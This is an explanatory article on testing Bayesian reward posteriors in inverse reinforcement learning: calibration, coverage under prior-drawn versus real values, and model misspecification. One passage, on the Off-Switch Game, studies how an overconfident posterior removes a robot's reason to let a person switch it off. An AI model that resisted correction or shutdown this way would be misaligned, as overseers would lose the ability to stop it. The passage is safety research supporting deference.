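# Testing a reward posterior: what coverage on prior-drawn rewards shows, and what it leaves untested about real people

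## What is a reward posterior, and what does coverage mean?

A reward posterior is a probability distribution over what a person might value, given a record of what the person did. AI systems that learn what people want from their behaviour can compute one and use it to report both a best guess and a range for how much someone cares about an outcome. The range is useful only if the true value falls inside it about as often as the system reports. Researchers usually check this in simulation. They make up a person's values, generate behaviour from those values, compute the posterior from that behaviour, and count how often the range contains the value they started with.

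### Learning rewards from behaviour

A reward function assigns each state or outcome a number for how much a person values it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and error, an engineer usually supplies the reward function and the system searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Writing the function by hand is difficult. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might award +1 for narrowing the speed gap with the car already in the lane, and −1 for widening it. That teaches the merging car to match the traffic's speed but not to keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to keep adjusting the function. Recordings of ordinary drivers on entry ramps already reflect how people balance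 these concerns.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from recordings like these. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998: given measurements of an agent's behaviour and of what it could perceive, plus a model of its surroundings, find the reward function it is optimising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early algorithms for the case where the behaviour is optimal.

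Real people make mistakes, though, and even flawless behaviour usually fits many rewards. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) imagine a person who shows a robot once how to place a vase in the centre of a table. The person might want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. One demonstration isn't enough to tell which, and some rewards remain indistinguishable however much data the robot gets.

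Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, responded by keeping all the candidate rewards and giving each a probability. Bayes' rule supplies the recipe:

p(r | D) = p(D | r) × p(r) / p(D)

Here r is a reward function and D is the recorded behaviour. The prior, p(r), is the probability of each reward before any behaviour is recorded. The choice model, p(D | r), is the assumed probability of the recorded behaviour if r were the person's reward. Statisticians call it the likelihood. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, then dividing by p(D) so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the reward posterior, p(r | D).

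The engineer has to supply both the prior and the choice model. Ramachandran and Amir suggested several priors. A uniform distribution suits an engineer who knows nothing in advance. A bell curve around zero, or the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, suits problems where most states hardly matter, and a distribution with one peak at low values and another at high values suits tasks with a few valuable goals. With any of these priors, the derivation treats the person's reward as "chosen from a (known) prior distribution". An experimenter can make that true in a simulation by drawing rewards from the prior, but a real person's values don't come from a distribution the engineer chose.

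In all but a few special cases, the posterior has no exact formula, so software has to approximate it. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods produce a long list of sample reward functions that appear in proportion to their posterior probability. Variational inference is faster and fits a simple shape, such as a bell curve, as closely to the posterior as that shape allows. Either approach can go wrong, so a computed posterior may differ from the one that Bayes' rule defines.

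### The Boltzmann-rational model

The standard choice model in this field is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. A person in state s picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ), or in full:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available to the person. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a now and act as well as possible from then on, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Because Q depends on r, the person's choices carry information about r.

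The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always taking the best action. If two actions have Q-values that differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and 99% at β = 5. For any β above 0, the person makes fewer mistakes as the difference in Q-values grows.

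The assumed β also controls how fast the posterior narrows. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally probable at first. Under one, coffee is worth 1 more than tea to this person, and under the other, it is worth 1 less. The person then picks coffee three times. Each choice multiplies the odds on the coffee reward by e^β, so an engineer who assumes β = 1 gives it a posterior probability of 95%. An engineer who assumes β = 2 gets 99.8% from the same three choices, only because of the assumption that the person chooses more reliably.

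*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) lists several other choice models. One applies the exponential rule to whole courses of action instead of single steps. In another, the person behaves rationally apart from occasional lapses. Others build in specific kinds of irrationality. Each model gives a different likelihood, and so in general a different posterior from the same behaviour. Boltzmann rationality remains the usual choice, and most methods need the designer to fix β in advance.

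### Why the width of the posterior matters

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a system that only maximizes expected reward can act on the posterior's mean alone, so the posterior's width around that mean doesn't affect its choices. The mean is no longer enough when the system has a reason to avoid bad outcomes in particular, or can learn more before it acts.

The width of a reward posterior can affect how cautious a robot is. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, describes a robot that encounters lava after its designer wrote a reward with only grass and dirt paths in mind. The written reward puts no penalty on lava, so a robot that took it literally would drive through. The paper's method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, but only for the terrain the designer had considered. A reward that penalises lava would have produced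 the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the posterior for the value of lava stays wide, and a planner that avoids risk steers around the lava. If the posterior had been narrow around "harmless", the same planner would have driven through it.

The width of the posterior also affects which demonstrations a robot requests. Brown and colleagues draw many rewards from the posterior and compute, for each state, how much the robot's current best plan would lose under each reward. The robot requests a demonstration in the state where the loss near the high end of that range is greatest, and it stops asking once that loss is below a safety threshold in every state. If the posterior is too narrow, the robot can therefore stop asking too early.

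*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a more recent method, which corrects the posterior before the robot asks any questions. It is based on the observation that people teaching a robot attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well clear of a laptop but give little thought to how close it passes to a person. A posterior built from those demonstrations can be misleading about the neglected aspect, and the robot then uses its first questions to correct the error. The method keeps the posterior as it is for the well-taught aspects, flattens it for the neglected ones, and concentrates it near zero for those that a language model labels irrelevant. The robot then asks for the comparison between two movements that should most reduce its uncertainty. In simulation, the method beat the standard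 approach by up to 30.8% when questions were few, and in a user study it significantly improved how well the robot recovered people's rewards.

A reward posterior bears most directly on safety when a robot uses it to decide whether to defer to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose U is the action's value to the person, being switched off is worth 0, and the robot's posterior for U is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Acting at once yields 1 on average. Deferring to a person who never errs yields 1.083, because she blocks the action whenever U is negative. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the advantage of deferring falls from 0.083 to about 0.004. With no uncertainty, the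 advantage is zero, and it becomes negative if the person sometimes errs. For example, a robot certain that U = 1 expects to lose 0.27 by deferring to a person who would wrongly stop it 27% of the time.

So an overconfident posterior can remove a robot's reason to accept correction, while one that is too wide makes the robot defer when it could usefully have acted. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when the spread of its belief matched that of the true Bayesian posterior. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result for people who reason well only within limits. To remain under such a person's supervision, a robot must explicitly model its uncertainty about her preferences. They do not prove that this is sufficient.

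### A one-parameter example

A single number is easier to reason about than a reward over many states, and it is enough to show how the intervals behave. Let θ be how much more a person values option A than option B, so θ is positive if they prefer A and negative if they prefer B.

The prior for θ is N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The person rates how much better A is than B. In the choice model, each rating y is θ plus an independent error drawn from N(0, 1). This model replaces the Boltzmann rule because it keeps the algebra short. The size of the error describes how reliable the person is, as β did before, with a smaller error meaning a more reliable person.

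Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the rating:

p(θ | y) ∝ exp(−θ²/2) × exp(−(y − θ)²/2) ∝ exp(−(θ − y/2)²)

The last expression is a bell curve with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so the posterior after one rating is N(y/2, 1/2). The mean is halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the rating because the prior and the rating have the same variance and so carry equal weight. If the rating is 2, the best estimate of θ is 1.

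A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. For a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. The posterior here has mean y/2 and standard deviation √(1/2), or about 0.707, so the interval is y/2 ± 1.163. For a rating of 2, it runs from −0.163 to 2.163. The width is the same for every rating because the posterior variance in this model doesn't depend on y.

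### Two kinds of coverage

An interval from −0.163 to 2.163 either contains this person's θ or it doesn't, and nobody can tell which from a single case. Coverage is how often the procedure's intervals contain the true value over repeated trials. The nominal level is how often they are supposed to, which is 90% here. If the intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time, they are overconfident, and if they contain it 99% of the time, they are wider than they need to be.

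The repeated trials used to measure coverage can be run in two ways. An experimenter can draw a new θ from N(0, 1) for each trial, generate a rating from it, compute the interval and check whether θ lies inside. The proportion of trials in which it does is the prior-averaged coverage, and each simulated θ is a prior-drawn truth. Alternatively, the experimenter can fix θ at one value, say 2, and generate a new rating from it for each trial. The proportion of intervals that contain θ is then the coverage at a fixed truth, which can be different for every θ.

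Prior-averaged coverage is the average of the fixed-truth figures, with each θ weighted by its probability under the prior, so it can match the stated level even when coverage is too low for some θ. For example, if 90% intervals contained the truth every time for half of the simulated people and 80% of the time for the other half, prior-averaged coverage would be exactly 90%. But each user of the system has one set of values, and for anyone in the second half, the intervals would miss 20% of the time, twice the stated rate.

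Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) checked prior-averaged coverage in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated 100 grid worlds of 64 squares and drew a true reward for each square from a bell curve centred on −1. A simulated expert with β = 2 gave five short demonstrations in each world. Their method, QVIRL, used the same bell curve as its prior and the same β in its choice model. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of squares, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk, a slower sampling method used as the reference, and 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method. Plots of AVRIL's posteriors show that they are far too narrow and pulled towards the prior's mean. When rewards and behaviour are generated from the model's own assumptions, 90% intervals from exact Bayesian inference contain the true reward 90% of the time on average, so a shortfall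 as large as AVRIL's points to a bad approximation.

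## Why does the posterior pass when the true rewards are drawn from its own prior?

The posterior passes because the simulation satisfies its assumptions. The experimenter draws each reward from the prior and each choice from the choice model. Applying Bayes' rule with the same prior and choice model therefore gives the correct probability that each reward produced the choices.

Counting simulated people shows why. An engineer who assumes β = 1 simulates 10,000 people, who each choose three times. Half have the reward that favours coffee by 1, and half have the equally probable reward that favours tea by 1. People with the coffee reward pick coffee 73.1% of the time, so about 1,954 of the 5,000 pick it all three times. About 97 of the 5,000 people with the tea reward do too. So 95% of the 2,051 people who picked coffee three times have the coffee reward, which matches the posterior probability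 after three coffees.

Another engineer assumes β = 2 and simulates 10,000 people with that value. About 3,417 people with the coffee reward and 8 with the tea reward pick coffee three times, so 99.8% of the people who pick coffee three times have the coffee reward, which again matches the posterior. If a real customer then orders three coffees, the odds that he has the coffee reward are 20 to 1 under the system that assumes β = 1 and 400 to 1 under the system that assumes β = 2. Both systems pass the test, though at most one has the right β for this customer.

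### The derivation

The argument works for any prior and any choice model. Write θ* for the simulated truth and y for the simulated behaviour. The experimenter draws θ* from the prior and then y from the choice model, so the probability of a particular pair is

p(θ*, y) = p(θ*) × p(y | θ*)

The pair has the same probability if one takes the behaviour first and the truth second:

p(θ*, y) = p(y) × p(θ* | y)

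The last factor is the posterior that Bayes' rule computes from this prior and this choice model. So if the experimenter collects all the trials that happened to produce the same y, the truths behind them follow the posterior for that y. An interval C(y) that holds 90% of the posterior probability therefore contains 90% of those truths:

P(θ* is in C(y) | y) = 0.90

This is true for every y, so it is also true on average over all the simulated behaviour. The *Simulation-Based Calibration* chapter in the user guide for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, describes such inference as "calibrated by construction".

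We can check this in the one-parameter example, where the rating is y = θ* + e and e is the person's error. The 90% interval is y/2 ± 1.163. The truth differs from the interval's centre by θ* − y/2, which equals (θ* − e)/2. Both θ* and e have variance 1, so this difference has variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, the same as the posterior variance. A draw from a bell curve with variance 1/2 falls within 1.163 of the centre 90% of the time, so the interval contains the truth 90% of the time.

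The derivation doesn't require sensible assumptions. If an engineer used a prior of N(50, 1), under which everyone hugely prefers option A, the intervals would still contain 90% of the true rewards she drew from it.

The test draws the true rewards from the prior and simulates behaviour with the choice model. It then computes the posterior using that prior, with that choice model as the likelihood. The derivation works because the prior and choice model are identical in both steps.

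Even exact inference can fail the test if the simulator and the inference use different models. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) drew the true slope of a regression line from a bell curve with standard deviation 10, but their inference assumed a standard deviation of 1, so the posteriors were too narrow. In the Stan chapter, the mismatch is instead in the errors, which occasionally take extreme values in the simulator but follow a bell curve in the fitted model. The estimates of the average still pass, but those of the spread clearly fail.

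A real person's values and way of choosing replace the simulator's copies of the prior and the choice model, so the derivation gives no guarantee for her. Even in the simulation, the 90% coverage holds for each set of choices y but not for each reward θ, so coverage for a particular person can differ from 90%.

### Simulation-based calibration

Exact inference has to pass when the simulator and the posterior share one model. A failure then points to a coding error or a poor approximation, which makes the test a useful check on software. Cook, Gelman and Rubin, in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* (2006), turned it into a general method, and Talts and colleagues developed it into simulation-based calibration (SBC). The steps are:

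1. Draw a truth θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate behaviour y from the choice model with that truth.
3. Run the software on y to get L draws from the computed posterior.
4. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than θ*. This number is the rank of the truth.
5. Repeat many times and compare the histogram of ranks with a flat one.

The histogram should be flat because, by the derivation above, θ* and the L draws all come from the same distribution. The true value θ* is equally likely to fall in any of the L + 1 positions among the draws. In an example from the Stan chapter, the true value is 1.01 and the four posterior draws are 1.07, −0.32, −0.99 and 1.51. Two of the draws are smaller than the true value, so its rank is 2. Over many repetitions, each rank from 0 to 4 should occur a fifth of the time.

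Flat ranks also imply correct coverage. With 99 draws, the true value has 100 possible positions, so a 90% interval, which leaves out the five lowest and the five highest, contains it 90% of the time. The histogram checks intervals of every width at once, while a coverage figure such as AVRIL's 52.1% checks only one width.

Cook and colleagues used the fraction of posterior draws below the truth instead of the count. When Talts and colleagues tried this on a simple regression that Stan computes very accurately, the results showed serious problems that did not exist. One reason is that the fraction can take only L + 1 values, so a test for a smooth distribution reports a fault even when the computation is correct. The other is that successive draws from a Markov chain resemble each other. Talts and colleagues therefore use ranks and keep only draws far enough apart in the chain to be nearly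 independent.

The shape of the histogram helps identify the fault. The ranks pile up at both ends if the computed posteriors are too narrow, because the true reward often falls outside the range of the draws, and in the middle if the posteriors are too wide. A slope means that the software systematically overestimates or underestimates the reward.

The method needs many truths because a single one can mislead. If θ* is 0 in the one-parameter example and the rating is 2.5, the correct interval runs from 0.087 to 2.413 and misses θ*. A faulty program that set both variances to 10 instead of 1 would produce an interval with the same centre but about three times as wide. That interval would contain θ*, so the faulty program would look better than the correct one on this trial.

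Random variation also limits what a small number of trials can show. With 100 independent trials, the standard error of a measured coverage of 90% is 3 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.3. Each trial needs a complete run of the inference software, which can take a lot of computation. *Simulation-based calibration*, a post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, points out that practical software is almost never exact, so the answer to whether it is perfectly calibrated is already known. The post recommends measuring how far off the software is instead.

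Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulated datasets for most of their experiments. Stan's standard Monte Carlo sampler produced a flat histogram on the simple regression. Its automatic variational method failed on the same model, greatly underestimating the slope. In a model of test-score gains at eight schools, SBC exposed a bias in the Monte Carlo sampler, and rewriting the model in an equivalent form removed it.

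These are all faults in the computation. Talts and colleagues state that SBC checks only this part of an analysis and can't establish whether a model is rich enough to describe the truth. SBC is verification, in a distinction that a reader's comment under the blog post borrows from software engineering. Verification checks that a program is consistent with its specification, and validation checks it against the outside world.

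### What a pass can miss

A posterior can pass the usual coverage test and still be badly wrong. For example, a program could ignore the person's rating and always return the prior, N(0, 1). Its 90% interval would always be ±1.645, and 90% of the simulated true rewards would fall inside because they are also drawn from N(0, 1). Its coverage would match that of exact inference, even though it had learned nothing about anyone.

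The interval's coverage errors cancel across ratings, so its coverage averaged over all ratings is 90%. When the rating is 0, the true reward follows N(0, 1/2), and the interval contains it 98% of the time. When the rating is 3, the true reward follows N(1.5, 1/2), and the interval contains it only 58% of the time.

One remedy is to estimate coverage for the data at hand. Lee, Nicholls and Ryder (2018), in *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets*, simulate many datasets, record whether the approximate interval contained the truth in each, and fit a regression that predicts coverage from features of the data. Applied to the program that ignores ratings, this would show the 58% coverage at a rating of 3. But the simulated truths still come from the user's prior, and the simulated data from the user's likelihood.

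Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, offer a remedy within SBC. They rank a test quantity that depends on both the parameter and the data, rather than ranking the parameter alone. They mainly recommend the likelihood, which measures how well a parameter value explains the simulated data.

In the one-parameter example, values of θ closer to the rating have higher likelihood. The true value produced the rating, so it tends to be closer to it than a random draw from the prior is, and it has the higher likelihood of the two about 70% of the time. If the draw came from the correct posterior instead, this would happen 50% of the time. The ranks of the likelihood therefore reveal the program's fault, even though the ranks of θ look perfect.

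Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with two correlated parameters. When the computed posterior was just the prior, the ranks of the parameters showed no problem, but the ranks of the likelihood showed large discrepancies after a handful of simulations. When the software left out one of three data points, about 20 simulations were enough to reveal the error. When it left out one of 20, the ranks of the overall likelihood still showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, although the ranks of the omitted point's likelihood revealed the error fairly quickly.

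Checking the likelihood also revealed a posterior that had the right distribution for each parameter but no correlation between parameters. This fault matters for rewards because a robot comparing two routes needs the total reward along each, and the uncertainty in a total depends on whether the errors in the individual rewards tend to go the same way. Intervals for single squares can all have correct coverage while the interval for a route is too narrow.

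Modrák and colleagues prove that, for any incorrect posterior, some data-dependent test quantity will reveal the error. Their proof uses the ratio of the correct posterior density to the computed one, which requires already knowing the correct posterior. The likelihood is a practical substitute.

Even with better test quantities, SBC only checks the software against the model. The true values and the data both come from a simulator, so SBC can't reveal a mismatch between the model and the process that produced real data. Modrák and colleagues advise combining SBC with checks that use the real data, such as posterior predictive checks, which test whether the fitted model would produce data like those observed. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023) gives the same advice for coverage tests, because the prior passes those too.

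### The gridworld test

The test of QVIRL followed this procedure for rewards, with the same prior, N(−1, 3), and the same β in the simulation and the inference. In the worlds that Bajgar and colleagues generated, the expert chose among five actions, but one time in ten a random action replaced its choice, and the inference accounted for this. The five demonstrations had at most five steps each, so they covered at most 25 of the 64 squares and left most of each world unvisited.

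The table sets two further measures beside the coverage of the true rewards.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% intervals | Expert action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | Average log density of the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 |

AVRIL's intervals missed about 3,070 of the 6,400 true rewards, whereas calibrated intervals would have missed about 640. The gap is far larger than chance would produce, since the standard error across worlds is 0.6 percentage points.

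The cause is that AVRIL requires its reward posterior to agree with a single learned estimate of the Q-values. A setting called λ controls how strictly they must agree. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) introduced AVRIL in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using this shortcut to avoid solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. Many sets of Q-values could explain the same demonstrations, so a posterior tied to one of them leaves out that uncertainty.

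In a smaller experiment by Bajgar and colleagues, AVRIL's result depended strongly on λ. The world had nine squares, and the correct posterior standard deviations were between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. With λ = 0.2, its standard deviations fell below 0.2 in five squares, and with λ = 0.5, they fell below 0.001 in eight. For the large test, the experimenters used the λ that worked best on ten separate worlds, but AVRIL's coverage was still only 52.1%.

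The setting that returns the prior shows that a method can get good coverage without learning from the demonstrations. In the large test, a method that ignored them and returned N(−1, 3) for every square would also have scored 90%. QVIRL does only slightly better than the prior on log density, which measures how much probability the posterior puts near the true reward. QVIRL scores −2.44, and the prior would score about −2.52 if the 3 is a standard deviation, which fits the paper's other figures. The difference is small because so few demonstrations give little information about most squares. AVRIL scores −7.57, so by this measure its posterior is much worse than the prior.

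The behaviour QVIRL produced is better evidence that it had learned something. Bajgar and colleagues planned a route through each world using the posterior's mean rewards, and scored it on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100. ValueWalk scored 75.4, QVIRL 70.8 and AVRIL −22.2.

A 90% interval also gives little information about the tails of the posterior, which matter most to a cautious planner. When the researchers planned for the worst 10% of cases, ValueWalk's policy averaged 62.1 in those cases and QVIRL's averaged 49.7. They take this as a sign that QVIRL captures the tails less well than the mean, although its coverage was nearly perfect.

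ValueWalk's 88.8% is about three standard errors below 90%. The method replaces a maximum over actions with a smooth approximation, which could account for some of the gap. The simulation also differs slightly from the prior used for inference. After drawing the rewards, the experimenters made the 10% of squares with the highest rewards terminal, so the episode ended there. A terminal square is therefore more likely to have a high reward, but the prior treats all squares alike.

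The test therefore showed that QVIRL approximates this posterior well for most purposes and that AVRIL does not. It could not show whether N(−1, 3) describes anything people value, or whether people choose as the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 2 predicts. In a separate experiment, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the wrong β, but they measured how well it predicted the expert's best action, not how often its intervals contained the true reward.

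Researchers have also checked reward posteriors by comparing two algorithms. In the 2024 paper that introduced ValueWalk, Bajgar and colleagues ran it alongside PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler, on a world of nine squares. They found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of samples for any square. This suggests that both samplers compute the same posterior, but again only for the assumed prior and choice model.

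The closest match to the QVIRL test is *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025), a study of moving crowds that infers how far each simulated agent senses its surroundings and how strongly it responds to different influences. In the coverage test, most intervals for the sensing distance were about the right width, and those for the response strengths were slightly too narrow. The paper attributes any such deviation to the approximation, because an exact posterior has correct coverage when the model is true.

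### Correcting intervals by simulation

If simulation shows that an approximate method's intervals are too narrow, it can also help estimate how much to widen them. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to find the widening factor. One tries many factors and keeps the one that brings coverage closest to the nominal level. The other measures how far each simulated true value lies above or below the centre of its posterior, in posterior standard deviations. If the posteriors have the right width, these distances have a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is 3, the posteriors are a third as wide as they should be, and the method multiplies their width by 3.

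Cai and colleagues tested both methods on a model like the one-parameter example, with a posterior they had deliberately made three times too narrow. Searching for the right coverage gave a correction factor of 2.98 for the 90% intervals, and using the distances gave 3.08. The corrected intervals contained the true value 89.6% and 90.9% of the time, respectively.

They also applied the method to the variational approximation for the eight-schools model. Widening the approximate posterior by the distance-based factor of 2.48 brought the coverage of 90% intervals to 90.9%. This made the intervals wider than those of exact inference, since the correct posterior was only about twice as wide as the approximate one. The extra width was necessary because the approximate posteriors were also off-centre, by amounts that varied between datasets.

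The same would probably happen with AVRIL. Some of its posteriors nearly collapse to a point and many sit too close to the prior's mean, so a single factor large enough to fix overall coverage would make some intervals much too wide and leave others too narrow. Making every posterior about 2.3 times as wide would correct the 52.1% coverage if they were all centred correctly and too narrow by the same factor.

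*Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (2023) sets aside 10% of the simulations and uses them to find how large the intervals must be to contain the required share of the simulated true values. On standard test problems, this step took less than a second after the main computation.

All of these corrections rely on simulated pairs of truth and data, so they are designed to give the right coverage under the assumed prior and choice model. Suppose an engineer assumes β = 2 when her customers choose with β = 1. If her software computes the posterior exactly, its intervals have the right coverage in her simulations, and recalibration doesn't change them.

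### Checking near the observed behaviour

A broad prior includes many rewards that the observed behaviour has already ruled out. Software might work well for most of the prior's rewards and fail for the few that remain plausible, so it seems better to concentrate the simulations on rewards that fit the behaviour. The Columbia blog post suggested drawing the simulated truths from the posterior instead of the prior, but warned that coverage might then no longer be correct.

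Cai and colleagues worked through the one-parameter example. Suppose the person's rating was 2, so the posterior is N(1, 1/2). The experimenter draws truths from this posterior, simulates a new rating from each, and computes a new posterior from the new rating and the original prior. The truths and the new ratings both average 1, but the original prior pulls each estimate halfway towards 0. The means of the new posteriors therefore average 0.5, which is too low.

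By Cai and colleagues' formulas, the exact 90% intervals now contain the true value 86% of the time. That figure would be 94% if the original rating had been 0, and 60% if it had been 4. The computation is correct, but the coverage is wrong because the true values come from a different distribution than the one the inference assumes.

Recalibrating on the basis of this test would make a correct posterior biased and overconfident. For a rating of 2, it would move the posterior mean from 1 to 1.5 and reduce the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues think the idea could still work for models of many related groups. With enough groups, the data determine the distribution the groups come from, so drawing a new group from the posterior is almost the same as drawing one from the correct prior.

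*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) restores the match by changing the inference as well. It draws true parameter values from the posterior for the observed data and simulates new data from each, as before, but then fits the model to the observed and simulated data together. The posterior from the observed data is now both the distribution the true values are drawn from and the prior that the simulated data update, so the original derivation applies and exact inference passes again.

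Säilynoja and colleagues demonstrate the benefit with a model of 50 groups with five observations each. This model has two mathematically equivalent forms that pose different problems for a sampler. Ordinary SBC showed no problems with either. They then conditioned on a dataset in which the groups differed a lot and the observations within each group were very similar. After 500 simulations, one form showed clear errors while the other performed well. On a dataset with the opposite pattern, only the form that had performed well showed clear errors. In another case study, a model of predator and prey populations, ordinary SBC showed problems that disappeared near the observed data.

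For reward inference, the observed data in posterior SBC could be a real person's behaviour. The check is then more relevant to her, because it tests the software on rewards that are plausible for her under the model. But her behaviour only determines the distribution from which the simulated true rewards are drawn. The choice model still generates all the new behaviour, so the check can't show whether her own choices follow that model. For example, someone whose θ is really 4, well above the top of the 90% interval, could give a rating of 2, and exact inference would still pass posterior SBC.

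## What happens when real people's values do not follow the prior?

If real people's values don't follow the prior, the intervals can miss far more people than they should, even when the choice model is right and the software computes the posterior exactly. The prior pulls every estimate towards its own mean, which improves the estimates for people whose values lie near that mean but worsens them for people whose values lie far from it.

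### Coverage at a fixed truth

In the one-parameter example, the 90% interval is y/2 ± 1.163, and the truth differs from its centre by (θ − e)/2, where e is the error in the person's rating. To find the coverage for one person, hold θ fixed and let only the error vary. The difference then follows a bell curve with mean θ/2 and standard deviation 1/2. The interval contains θ if the difference lies between −1.163 and 1.163, so

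coverage at θ = Φ(2.326 − θ) − Φ(−2.326 − θ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from N(0, 1) is below x, and 2.326 is 1.163 divided by the standard deviation, 1/2. At θ = 2, the first term is Φ(0.326) = 0.63 and the second is almost zero, so the interval contains the true value 63% of the time.

| True θ | Average centre of the interval | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98% |
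| 1 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 2 | 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 4 | 2 | 5% |

Negative values of θ have the same coverage as positive ones. Weighted by the prior, these figures average 90%. About 70% of prior-drawn people have a θ within 1.04 of zero, and their coverage averages 96%. Coverage averages 76% for the other 30%, who account for about seven in ten of the misses.

The interval has the same width for everyone, so its width can't show that it is a bad fit for a particular person. Someone with θ = 3 who makes no error gives a rating of 3, but her interval runs from 0.34 to 2.66, which excludes her true value.

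### A different population

The coverage that a system's users experience is the average of the fixed-truth figures, weighted by how common each θ is among those users. If their values follow N(m, s²), the difference (θ − e)/2 has mean m/2 and variance (s² + 1)/4, and the same steps as before give

coverage = Φ((2.326 − m)/√(1 + s²)) − Φ((−2.326 − m)/√(1 + s²))

Setting m = 0 and s = 1 gives the same 90% coverage as the coverage test. If people's values instead follow N(0, 2²), with twice the standard deviation the prior assumes, coverage falls to 70%. In this population, 32% of people have a θ beyond ±2, where coverage is 63% or less, compared with only 5% under the prior.

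If values instead follow N(2, 1), the prior has the right spread but the wrong centre, and coverage falls to 59%. In almost all the misses, the whole interval is below the true value, so a system that served this population would keep underestimating how much its users prefer A. A prior that is too wide gives conservative intervals, with 96% coverage if values follow N(0, 0.5²).

The coverage test would still give 90% in all these cases. The figures are for a single rating, and more ratings from the same person would reduce the prior's influence.

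### When the reward model leaves out a feature

The prior N(0, 1) gives values near θ = 4 a very small but nonzero probability. The problem is harder when the true reward isn't among the candidates. Robots that learn from people typically compute a reward as a weighted sum of predefined features, such as speed or distance from a laptop, and the reward posterior is a distribution over the weights. Leaving a feature out amounts to being certain that its weight is 0. A reward with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever the person does.

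If the robot's model omits a feature the person cares about, the posterior attributes her behaviour to the features it includes. Suppose a person compares two routes for a robot carrying coffee. Route A passes one unit farther from the laptop than route B, and also one unit farther from her. She doesn't care about the laptop, so her true weight on it is 0, but her weight on distance from herself is 3. Her ratings of A over B follow N(3, 1). If the robot's model includes only the laptop, it computes the usual interval, y/2 ± 1.163, for the laptop weight. That interval contains the true weight of 0 only when the rating is between −2.326 and 2.326, which happens 25% of the time. The robot computes no interval for her weight on distance from herself.

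*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) points out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, because a posterior only compares the candidate rewards with one another and doesn't test whether any of them is right. The paper's remedy is to infer the rationality coefficient β together with the reward weights. If some set of weights explains the behaviour well, the posterior favours those weights and a high β. If none does, the person looks careless under every candidate, and the posterior spreads over all the weights at the lowest values of β. The method has to fix the overall size of the weights, because doubling them and halving β gives the same choice probabilities.

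The researchers tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the model had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights, as the researchers had hoped.

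The signal was less reliable in two other cases. In the first, the person was in a different position. Some routes that avoided the body also stayed clear of the laptop, and the method inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. This is the same error as in the two-route example. In the second, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table. The ideal path under the robot's model dropped to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked careless even though the model contained the right feature. A low β can therefore mean a missing feature or just an awkward task, and a feature can be missing even when β is high.

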